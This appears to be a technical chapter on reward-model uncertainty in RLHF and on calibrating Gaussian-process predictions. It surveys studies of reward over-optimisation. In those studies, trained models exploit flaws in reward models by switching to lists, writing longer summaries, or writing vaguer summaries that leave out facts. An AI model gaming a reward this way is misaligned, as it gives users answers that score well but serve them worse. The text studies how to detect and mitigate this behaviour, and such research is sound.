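A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Training nearly always assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

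This is the probit likelihood with a logistic curve in place of the Gaussian one. Under this model, people choose the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 98% if they differ by 4. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ is the reward of the preferred answer and $r^-$ is the reward of the other. A pair has a loss of 0.13 if the model ranks it correctly by a margin of 2, and 2.13 if the model ranks it wrongly by the same margin.

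Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for that prompt does not change any comparison. Two reward models can therefore score the same answer 3 and 8 and still make the same prediction for every comparison, which makes it hard to interpret the difference between their scores as uncertainty.

### Why optimising hard against a reward model fails

Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. A simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Both methods search for high rewards, so they tend to find answers that the reward model overrates, as in the optimizer's curse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one.

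Asking people to judge every answer along the way would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised against those. It measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. With $d$ for the square root of that divergence, the gold reward under best-of-$n$ sampling followed

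$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$, while the learned reward keeps rising.

The usual safeguard is a KL divergence penalty. In these experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward reached at a given divergence, so it acted mostly like early stopping.

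Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe what over-optimised answers look like. In their data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

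### A Gaussian process on a language model's features

A well-calibrated reward model would be uncertain about such answers. Computing an exact posterior over billions of network weights is infeasible, so a common approach treats only the last layer's weights $\theta$ as uncertain. The language model turns each prompt and answer into a feature vector $z$, usually with a few thousand entries, and the reward is the weighted sum $\theta^\top z$.

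If $\theta$ has the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^{-1} I)$, the reward is a GP with the linear kernel $z^\top z'/\lambda$. This is the same construction as in the example with honesty and kindness, except that nobody chose the features by hand. Because the data are comparisons, the method again uses the Laplace approximation. With $\hat\theta$ for the weights at the peak, the reward and its standard deviation are

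$$\hat\theta^\top z \quad\text{and}\quad u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where

$$H = \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I.$$

The matrix $H$ measures how much the data and the prior together pin down each combination of weights. Its parts work as follows:

- $z_i^+ - z_i^-$ is the difference between the features of the preferred answer and those of the other one. Any feature that the two answers share cancels, so the comparison provides no information about its weight.
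- Multiplying this difference by its own transpose gives a matrix that reduces the uncertainty along that one direction and no other.
- $w_i = \sigma(\Delta_i)(1 - \sigma(\Delta_i))$, where $\Delta_i$ is the fitted gap in reward. It is 0.25 when the model considers both answers equally likely to win and 0.02 when it gives one of them a 98% chance, because a predictable choice provides little information.
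- $\lambda I$ comes from the prior. It sets the uncertainty in directions that no comparison covers.

$H$ has one row per feature however many comparisons there are, unlike the matrix of a full GP.

*RewardUQ* (2026) tests this Bayesian linear head among other methods and follows earlier work in omitting the weights $w_i$. The weights depend on $\hat\theta$, so a system that keeps collecting comparisons would have to recompute the whole sum after every update. Without them, each new comparison adds one term. But no $w_i$ exceeds 0.25, so replacing them all with 1 gives every comparison at least four times its correct weight. Where the data dominate the prior, the standard deviation is then at most half what it should be.

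A small example shows both this effect and a more basic property of linear kernels. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and use of lists. In 100 comparisons, one answer is more accurate by 1, both use lists equally, and the more accurate answer wins 74 times. With $\lambda = 1$, the fitted weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for lists:

| Features (accuracy, lists) | Reward | Standard deviation with $w_i$ | Standard deviation without $w_i$ |
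|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| $(1, 3)$ | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $(1, 30)$ | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Gap between $(1, 3)$ and $(0, 3)$ | 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The head correctly assigns high uncertainty to answers full of lists. But as with any linear kernel, the standard deviation is proportional to the length of $z$, so an answer unlike anything in the data would get a reward near 0 with almost no uncertainty if its features were all near zero.

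### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian linear head with three methods that measure uncertainty by disagreement:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Language model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | Disagreement among 20 small networks that share the features $z$ | Frozen |
| Ensemble of adapters | Disagreement among 8 versions of the model, each with its own small set of added weights | Adapted |
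| Dropout | Disagreement among 20 runs with different features switched off at random | Fine-tuned |
| Bayesian linear head | $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$ | Frozen |

The dropout method has no separate reward model. Its reward is based on how much more probable an answer has become since fine-tuning began.

The training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, a Skywork dataset with about 77,000, and the Tulu 3 dataset with about 273,000. The language models were general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork versions with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork versions had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Adapters and dropout need more computation, so they were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The test was RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

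One of the measures was the expected calibration error. It sorts the predicted probabilities into $M$ bins and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\text{actual frequency}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\,\right|,$$

where bin $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions. If a model predicts 90% for 60 pairs and is right about 80% of them, and predicts 60% for 40 pairs and is right about 60%, its error is 0.06. A model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would score a perfect 0.

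*RewardUQ* also measures the confident-but-false rate, which is the share of all test pairs on which the model's prediction is confident but wrong. Each answer gets the interval $r \pm \beta u$, and a prediction is confident if the two intervals in a pair don't overlap. If a model gets 200 of 1,000 pairs wrong, 40 of them confidently, its rate is 4%. The paper's overall ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident false ones.

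The linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback, the dataset on which the researchers had tuned every method's settings. The choice of starting model mattered greatly. Both methods with frozen features did much better on the Skywork models than on the general ones, where they fell behind the two methods that also train the language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to the larger models' overconfidence.

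Most methods kept the expected calibration error below 0.1. This error measures the calibration of the predicted probabilities, which depend only on the rewards, so it does not test $u$. A separate measure tests whether the actual frequencies fall outside the bounds that the intervals imply. Its errors were mostly below 0.04, but very wide intervals would also give low errors.

The intervals also ignore the covariance between the two answers. In the example above, the gap between $(1, 3)$ and $(0, 3)$ is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the more accurate answer is almost certainly better. But each answer has a standard deviation of 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, which *RewardUQ* uses for the linear head, the intervals run from −0.5 to 2.5 and from −1.5 to 1.5. These overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident.

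The prior is also inconsistent, because the method as printed fits $\theta$ to the average loss per comparison but sums over comparisons in $H$, with the same $\lambda$ in both. With 62,000 comparisons, the fit corresponds to a prior precision 62,000 times the one in $H$. This makes the uncertainty in directions without data far larger than the fitted model implies, while the missing weights make it too small elsewhere.

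*RewardUQ* did not train any language model against these rewards, in order to study the uncertainty separately from the complications of reinforcement learning. But the answers in RewardBench did not come from a search for ones that fool a reward model, so good results there are weak evidence of good results on over-optimised answers.

### What the features cannot separate

The linear head's uncertainty depends on an answer only through its features $z$. If the language model gives a good answer and a bad one the same features, they get the same reward and the same standard deviation, and no number of comparisons can separate them. $H$ is also computed with the features held fixed, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about whether pretraining, or the 26 million comparisons behind the Skywork models, produced the right ones.

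Eisenstein and colleagues found that this omission matters. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. When one of them picked the best of many answers, reward models built on the same pretrained model also rated that answer highly, but those built on a different one rated it significantly lower. A method that varies only what comes after the features will therefore miss most errors that come from the features themselves.

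RM-Bench is a harder test than RewardBench. Its hard subset pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one in a more appealing style. A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that its features represent style much more strongly than correctness, though it doesn't prove that the two answers have identical features. GPT-4o-mini similarly failed to distinguish shaving an elder's beard from cutting it off to shame him.

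One remedy is to make the features preserve distances. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes SNGP, which limits how much each layer of a network can stretch its input (spectral normalisation) and puts an approximate GP on top. Inputs far from the training data then tend to stay far away in feature space, so the GP can assign them high uncertainty.

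Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, applied SNGP to Llama 3.1 8B with 6,766 training comparisons. They replaced the linear head's features with

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2\sigma_k^2/D}\;\cos(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the language model's feature vector, $\sigma_k^2$ sets the prior variance, and the $D$ rows of $W$ and entries of $b$ are random and fixed. A linear model on these cosines approximates a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. Cosines stay between −1 and 1, so the variance can't grow without limit as $h$ gets longer. Xu and colleagues also kept the weights $w_i$, which they calculated in one extra pass through the data.

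Their model takes both answers as input and predicts the difference in reward between them. They argue that uncertainty about a single answer's reward isn't well defined under Bradley–Terry, because the model determines rewards only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Adding the GP lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, and accuracy fell steadily as the predicted uncertainty rose.

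### Asking when the reward model is uncertain

Xu and colleagues used this uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. If it exceeded a threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that judges more accurately but much more slowly. As a control, they sent the same number of pairs at random:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Uncertain pairs sent to judge | Random pairs sent to judge | Judge alone |
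|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (42.5% of pairs sent) | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench (44.1% of pairs sent) | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, this took 609 seconds, against 1,113 for sending every pair to the judge.

They then used the combination to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the model's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs went to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar number of randomly chosen pairs did. These gains are much smaller than those on the benchmarks. The experiment measured final quality, not whether true reward eventually fell, so it is only indirect evidence about over-optimisation.

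Uncertainty can also be used to choose which answers people compare. An early attempt with ensembles did no better than random selection. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, give part of the reason. Labelling happens in large batches, and picking the most uncertain pairs fills a batch with near-duplicates because similar pairs have similar uncertainty. Their method adds a bonus for prompts in sparsely covered parts of feature space. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection for summaries of Reddit posts and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles.

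### Penalising uncertain rewards

Instead of asking people about uncertain rewards, one can reduce those rewards. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five reward models trained from different random seeds, using a gold reward model in place of people. They compared the ensemble's mean score, its lowest score, and its mean minus a multiple of its variance.

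With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. There was no over-optimisation when using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising its variance, even with 12,500 answers per prompt, but using the mean did lead to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

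Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences instead of a gold model's, got less encouraging results. In best-of-$n$ sampling for summaries, a single reward model picked summaries that beat the original model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds reached 90%. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, which usually did about as well as the mean minus the standard deviation. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out errors, not from penalising uncertainty. The ensembles did not prevent the shift to lists or the longer summaries, because all their members favoured them.

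Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this mathematically. Suppose each of $J$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J - 1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J - 1}{J}(1 - \rho).$$

With five models and uncorrelated errors ($\rho = 0$), the mean's error has variance $0.2\sigma^2$ and the disagreement is $0.8\sigma^2$. With $\rho = 0.9$, these become $0.92\sigma^2$ and $0.08\sigma^2$, so the ensemble is much less accurate but looks much more certain. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error, because the models would give the same scores if they were right and the true quality were different. Detecting a shared error requires outside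 evidence, such as a human check.

If the error in the predicted mean reward has standard deviation $s$ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the reward of the top-scoring answer among $K$ is overestimated on average by at most $s\sqrt{2 \log K}$, not counting any constant error shared by all answers to the prompt. That is 2.4 standard deviations for 16 answers and 4.3 for 10,000. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that if the reward models in an ensemble are unbiased, the shortfall in true reward shrinks as one over the square root of their number, but adding more models does not remove a bias they share.

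How large should a penalty be? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer by imagining an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one. The adversary pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two distributions. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the worst case is

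$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

They set $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. As $\beta$ grows, the rule approaches the plain mean. For an ensemble, the exact version of the rule approaches the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

The variance in this formula must be accurate. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a true standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty should be 1.25, but if the model estimates half that standard deviation, the penalty is only 0.31. Hahami and colleagues also acknowledge that they use the same $\beta$ for both purposes for simplicity. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the formula multiplies the variance by 50, whereas the best multiplier Coste and colleagues found for best-of-$n$ sampling was 0.5. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments that could show which multiplier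 is better. They also show that a standard Bayesian derivation, with no adversary, gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which raises the reward of uncertain answers.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty of the form $\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$, which has the same form as the linear head's uncertainty. But here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features of answers that the language model gave before reinforcement learning, so the penalty is large for answers with unusual features, even if the comparisons covered those features well.

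### Learning how much people disagree

None of these penalties distinguishes an answer that divides people from one that everyone finds mediocre. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer a mean reward $r$ and its own noise level $s$, so that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right).$$

As with the robot's reward, comparisons alone can't determine the zero point or the scale of these numbers. Fang and colleagues add two "anchor" labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If the answer exceeds them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

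$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1).$$

With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time has $r = 0$ and $s = 1$. An answer that exceeds them 69% and 31% of the time also has $r = 0$, but $s = 2$, so opinions about it differ more.

The method improved both the reward model and the language models trained with it on four datasets in which people or AI judges often disagreed. However, the anchor labels came from applying the thresholds to a single score per answer, given by another reward model or an AI judge. Such a score can't show how often people would put an answer above a threshold, which the theorem requires. Also, $s$ measures aleatoric uncertainty, and a small $s$ for an answer unlike any in the training data may just be a bad extrapolation, so it wouldn't reveal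 over-optimisation.

### Updating from a few examples

Most reward models stay fixed after training, even if a new user has unusual preferences. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a model that takes a few example comparisons as input, along with the pair it has to judge. It outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that one answer is better. The mean is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and a concentration $\tau$ measures how certain the model is of it. Adding more examples raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 60.5% to 70.8% without further training.

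Hong and colleagues also reversed the preferences in some of the examples about moral dilemmas to test whether the model's choices would shift in proportion. The model's calibration error was lower than that of a language model acting as a judge. Calibration error here measures how closely the choices match the mix of views in the examples, not whether either view is right.

The stated certainty is less informative than a GP's. The training loss has a penalty that pulls the output towards a uniform distribution and weakens as the number of examples $N$ grows. Hong and colleagues show that the ideal output for a training pair has

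$$\tau = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, this is 3 for one example and 18 for sixteen. The formula contains nothing about the examples themselves, so, unlike with a GP, sixteen irrelevant examples would ideally produce the same $\tau$ as sixteen relevant ones.

The same result limits the ideal predicted probability to 67% with one example and 94% with sixteen. Hong and colleagues say this guarantees against over-optimisation, by which they mean predicted probabilities that approach 100% on the training data. The limit doesn't prevent a language model from finding new answers that the reward model overrates.

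## When the stated uncertainty is wrong: testing and repairing calibration

An agent that penalises uncertain actions, or asks a person about them, needs standard deviations of about the right size. A GP's intervals are calibrated on average if value functions are drawn from its prior, but with the wrong kernel they can be badly miscalibrated, even when the predictions are almost as good as possible.

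### A length-scale three times too long

Suppose the true value function comes from a squared-exponential GP with prior variance 1 and length-scale 1, but the model assumes a length-scale of 3. It gets one noise-free observation, $f(0)$, and has to predict $f(1)$.

Under the model, the two values have a correlation of $e^{-1/18} \approx 0.946$. The prediction is therefore $0.946\,f(0)$, with variance $1 - 0.946^2 = 0.105$ and a standard deviation of 0.32. The true correlation is only $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, so the actual error has variance

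$$1 + 0.946^2 - 2(0.946)(0.607) \approx 0.747,$$

a standard deviation of 0.86. The 95% interval reaches 0.64 either side of the prediction and contains $f(1)$ only about 54% of the time.

A model with the right kernel would predict $0.607\,f(0)$, with a typical error of 0.80. The wrong length-scale makes the error only 9% larger, but it makes the predicted standard deviation too small by a factor of 2.7. Someone who checked only prediction accuracy would hardly notice a problem.

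Rivera (2026) proves in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* that the expected squared error under a wrong kernel equals the expected squared error of the best possible prediction plus a term for weighting the data wrongly. Here the two terms are 0.632 and 0.115. The model's variance of 0.105 is far below the first term alone, so most of the overconfidence comes from the model overstating how much knowing $f(0)$ reduces uncertainty about $f(1)$.

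Understating the length-scale is safer than overstating it, as with similarities between actions. If the true length-scale is 3 and the model uses 1, the model's standard deviation is 0.80, the typical error is 0.47, and the 95% intervals contain the true value 99.9% of the time.

### Why fitting the hyperparameters may not help

Fitting can't help in this example, because a single observation has the same marginal likelihood under every length-scale. More observations help, but a function can look smooth at the observed points and be rough between them. For example, $\sin(2\pi x)$ is zero at every whole number, so ratings at whole numbers would make it look flat.

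Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, studied this problem in a simplified model, with the smoothness of the prior set by marginal likelihood. The resulting credible sets (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) fall below their stated coverage for some functions in a standard smoothness class, even though the estimates converge at nearly the best possible rate. Coverage recovers for a more regular subclass of functions, but one can't be sure from the data that the true function belongs to it. Nickl (2014), in a *Discussion* of the paper, notes that even this coverage is not exactly the stated level.

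With a squared-exponential kernel, coverage can fall to zero as data accumulate if marginal likelihood sets the length-scale. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) cites a proof by Hadji and Szabó that this can happen for a large class of functions, because the credible sets shrink faster than the errors. Inflating the sets or fitting the length-scale differently restores coverage, but only under further assumptions about the function.

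Fitting the length-scale also can't fix the wrong kind of kernel. Rivera fitted a squared-exponential kernel to data from a much rougher Matérn process on a square. At a point near the centre, the 95% intervals contained the true value 62% of the time with 36 observations and 63% with 100. Rivera proved that when the kernel's smoothness is wrong, the extra error from misweighting the data approaches a positive constant as the observations become denser.

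Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a Bayesian posterior does not automatically guarantee coverage. They propose judging a prior by how often its intervals contain new observations, either on average over possible training sets or for the worst training set. The worst-case standard is closer to what a robot's owner needs, since the robot will have only one training set.

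### A guarantee for functions of bounded norm

Another kind of guarantee treats the value function as fixed instead of random. A kernel defines a norm $\|f\|_k$, which measures how large and how rough a function is relative to that kernel. For a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i k(x, x_i)$, the squared norm is $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j)$. If the norm is at most $B$ and the observations have no noise, then at every input

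$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \leq B\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation.

The proof is short. The norm comes from an inner product for which $f(x) = \langle f, k(x, \cdot)\rangle$. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observations, $\mu(x) = \sum_i w_i f(x_i)$, so

$$f(x) - \mu(x) = \Big\langle f,\; k(x, \cdot) - \sum_i w_i k(x_i, \cdot)\Big\rangle.$$

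The squared norm of the function on the right of the inner product equals the posterior variance, and an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms.

With noisy observations, a larger multiplier $\beta$ replaces $B$, and with high probability the bound $|f(x) - \mu(x)| \leq \beta\sigma(x)$ holds at all inputs at once, including rare catastrophes as well as ordinary actions.

$B$ is rarely known. The posterior mean has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through the observations, so data can show that a proposed bound is too low but never that it is high enough. With a length-scale of 1, noise-free ratings of $+1$ at $x = 0$ and $-1$ at $x = 1$ show that the norm is at least 2.25. The norm is much larger if the true function also has a deep, narrow dip between these points, which the two ratings cannot reveal.

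The bound also depends on choosing the right kernel. The bump $e^{-x^2/2}$ has norm 1 under a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1. Under one with length-scale 3, its norm is infinite, so the theorem provides no bound. Functions drawn from a squared-exponential GP also have infinite norm under that GP's kernel, so this guarantee and the one for random functions apply to different functions.

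In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyze a robot that learns from comparisons and seeks out promising but uncertain trajectories. They assume that the reward has a norm of at most $B_r$, and they also bound the norm of the robot's environment. Errors then stay within $\beta\sigma$. They call this property "well-calibrated", but it doesn't mean that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. With further assumptions about the planner, they prove that the robot's total loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

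The theory doesn't include a way to find $B_r$, and the experiments didn't need one because they used ensembles of neural networks in place of GPs and tuned the weight on uncertainty automatically. The success rate, averaged over training on ten simulated manipulation tasks, was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% without the uncertainty bonuses. This is good evidence that uncertainty can guide exploration, but it doesn't test the error bound. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles may not be as well calibrated as the theory requires.

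### Coverage and the probability integral transform

Calibration is easier to test than a norm. The simplest test is to count how many held-out ratings fall inside their predicted intervals, with rating noise included in the interval width. The ratings must be held out because a GP fitted to noise-free data passes through every observation, so its coverage on the training data is perfect.

A small test set reveals little about calibration. Wynn and colleagues tested their agent on 25 unseen actions. If a model's 95% intervals covered only 85% of ratings, they would still have a 25% chance of containing at least 23 of the 25.

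The probability integral transform (PIT) checks every confidence level at once. For each held-out rating $y$, with predicted mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, calculate

$$u = \Phi\left(\frac{y - m}{s}\right).$$

If the predictions are calibrated, the values of $u$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the length-scale example, 27% of them would fall below 0.05 and 27% above 0.95, so a histogram would be U-shaped. Intervals that are too wide produce a hump in the middle instead. The largest gap between the cumulative share of $u$ values and an even spread summarises the result, and is 0.22 in the example. Unlike the expected calibration error of a reward model, this test checks the standard deviation itself.

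### Validating the kernel

Coverage and the PIT check each prediction separately, so they ignore the covariances between actions. *Kernel Model Validation* (Graziani and Ngom, 2025) tests the covariances too. Graziani and Ngom had run into the problem in their own program, which searches for manufacturing settings that give a product the desired features. The program would approach a known solution and then circle it for many iterations, and the new data it collected were very unlikely under its predictions.

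Their test uses the Mahalanobis distance. With $r$ for the vector of held-out errors and $C$ for their predicted covariance matrix,

$$\chi^2 = r^\top C^{-1} r.$$

If the model is right, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean equals the number of held-out points. Graziani and Ngom's program now adds a term to its kernel whenever the statistic is repeatedly implausible under that distribution. One run that had taken 136 iterations to converge took 18 with the improved program.

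Checking the covariances can reveal errors that coverage misses. The unrated actions at $x = 5$ and $x = 5.1$ each had a standard deviation of 1, but their difference had a standard deviation of only 0.10. If the errors turn out to be 0.25 and −0.25, both are well inside their intervals, but the difference is off by five standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance is 25, when the expected value is 2. This kind of error is to be expected if "lend her the money" and "steal her money" are close together in the model's representation. Noise makes it harder to detect. If each value comes from a single rating with noise variance 0.1, a difference of 0.5 is only 1.1 standard deviations.

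Errors that are too large can also cancel out errors that are too small. Graziani and Ngom therefore split the errors into independent combinations, convert each one to a number between 0 and 1 much as the PIT does, and fit a Beta distribution to the results. Parameters of (1, 1) mean an even spread. They tried this on one function drawn from a Matérn GP with smoothness 3/2, using 80 held-out points:

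| Kernel of the fitted model | Mahalanobis distance (80 expected) | p-value | Fitted Beta parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 129 | 0.0004 | 0.63, 0.76 |
| Matérn, smoothness 5/2 | 85.8 | 0.31 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Matérn, smoothness 3/2 (correct) | 80.7 | 0.46 | 0.98, 1.01 |

The test clearly rejects the squared-exponential kernel but not the slightly wrong Matérn kernel. Graziani and Ngom consider that acceptable, since every kernel is somewhat wrong in practice and only has to be adequate for its purpose. They also warn that the result holds only for cases like the held-out ones. For example, a test on widely spaced points may provide little evidence about predictions over short distances.

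### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the Gaussian assumption with a record of past errors. Suppose we have 19 held-out errors, each divided by its predicted standard deviation, and a new case whose error we scale the same way. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so there is a 90% chance that it lies between the smallest and largest of the 19. To get a 90% interval, we multiply those two errors by the new case's predicted standard deviation and add its predicted value. This works no matter how wrong the kernel is, provided that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely.

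Pion and Vazquez adapt a version called CPS-GP, which doesn't require setting data aside. For each possible value of the new case, it adds that value to the data and ranks its error among the errors the GP makes when predicting each observation from the others. This produces a whole predictive distribution. With few observations, the intervals can be infinite, and a 95% interval is certain to be finite only with at least 39 observations.

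The guarantee holds on average over datasets and requires choosing the hyperparameters on separate data. Setting that data aside can increase the prediction error. On a difficult six-dimensional function with 30 observations, reserving half of them for choosing the hyperparameters raised the typical error from 0.39 to 1.11. Pion and Vazquez therefore reused the same data in their main comparisons, which makes the coverage approximate.

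Their other method, BCR-GP, has no such guarantee but produces smooth distributions. It keeps the GP's predictions and fits a more flexible bell curve, with adjustable width and tails, to the standardised leave-one-out errors. The fit is uncertain, so the method uses one of the wider plausible curves. In the version below, there is a 10% posterior probability that the errors are more spread out than the chosen curve.

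Pion and Vazquez tested the methods on standard noise-free functions, with 20 observations per input dimension and 100 repetitions. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value and, in brackets, their average width relative to the plain GP's. Jackknife+ is an existing conformal method based on leave-one-out errors.

| Function | Plain GP | CPS-GP | BCR-GP | Jackknife+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
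| Goldstein–Price | 88% | 93% (4.4) | 93% (4.1) | 93% (1.6) |
| Rosenbrock | 91% | 93% (1.3) | 94% (1.4) | 93% (1.1) |
| Dixon–Price | 92% | 93% (1.7) | 94% (1.7) | 93% (1.1) |
| Ackley | 93% | 93% (1.1) | 95% (1.2) | 93% (1.0) |
| Hartmann (3 dimensions) | 95% | 94% (1.6) | 96% (1.6) | 94% (1.0) |
| Branin | 100% | 95% (2.1) | 97% (1.9) | 95% (0.6) |

Coverage generally moved towards 95%, but the interval widths are harder to interpret. Pion and Vazquez describe BCR-GP's intervals as the narrowest among the well-calibrated methods, yet jackknife+ had similar coverage with much narrower ones. On Branin, the intervals from CPS-GP and BCR-GP were on average about twice as wide as the plain GP's but contained the true value less often. A few runs with extremely wide intervals could have raised the average widths.

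The restriction to noise-free observations is a serious limitation for learned values. Pion and Vazquez note that when observations are noisy, coverage of the underlying function generally can't be guaranteed without a model of the noise. Conformal prediction can still guarantee coverage of the next rating, but not of the value behind it.

### Correcting the variance locally

BCR-GP applies the same curve everywhere, so it widens all the intervals by the same factor. Rivera's correction can vary from place to place:

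1. Leave out a fifth of the data at a time, predict it from the rest, and repeat with twenty random divisions.
2. At each observed input, average the squared errors, subtract an estimate of the noise variance, and divide by the average variance that the model gave. A ratio of 2 means that the squared error was twice what the model implied.
3. Limit each ratio to between 0.5 and 4, because a single squared error is a very noisy measurement.
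4. Multiply the variance at a new input by a weighted geometric average of the ratios, with more weight on nearby inputs.
5. Widen the interval further if the standardised errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

In Rivera's simulations, the fitted model always had a squared-exponential kernel, while the true function ranged from equally smooth to very rough. For the central point with 100 observations on a grid, 1,000 repetitions gave the following coverage of 95% intervals, with average lengths in brackets:

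| True kernel | Uncorrected GP | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential (model correct) | 94% (0.98) | 99% (1.67) |
| Matérn, smoothness 5/2 | 88% (1.27) | 96% (1.88) |
| Matérn, smoothness 3/2 | 82% (1.48) | 94% (2.14) |
| Matérn, smoothness 1/2 | 63% (2.11) | 86% (3.65) |

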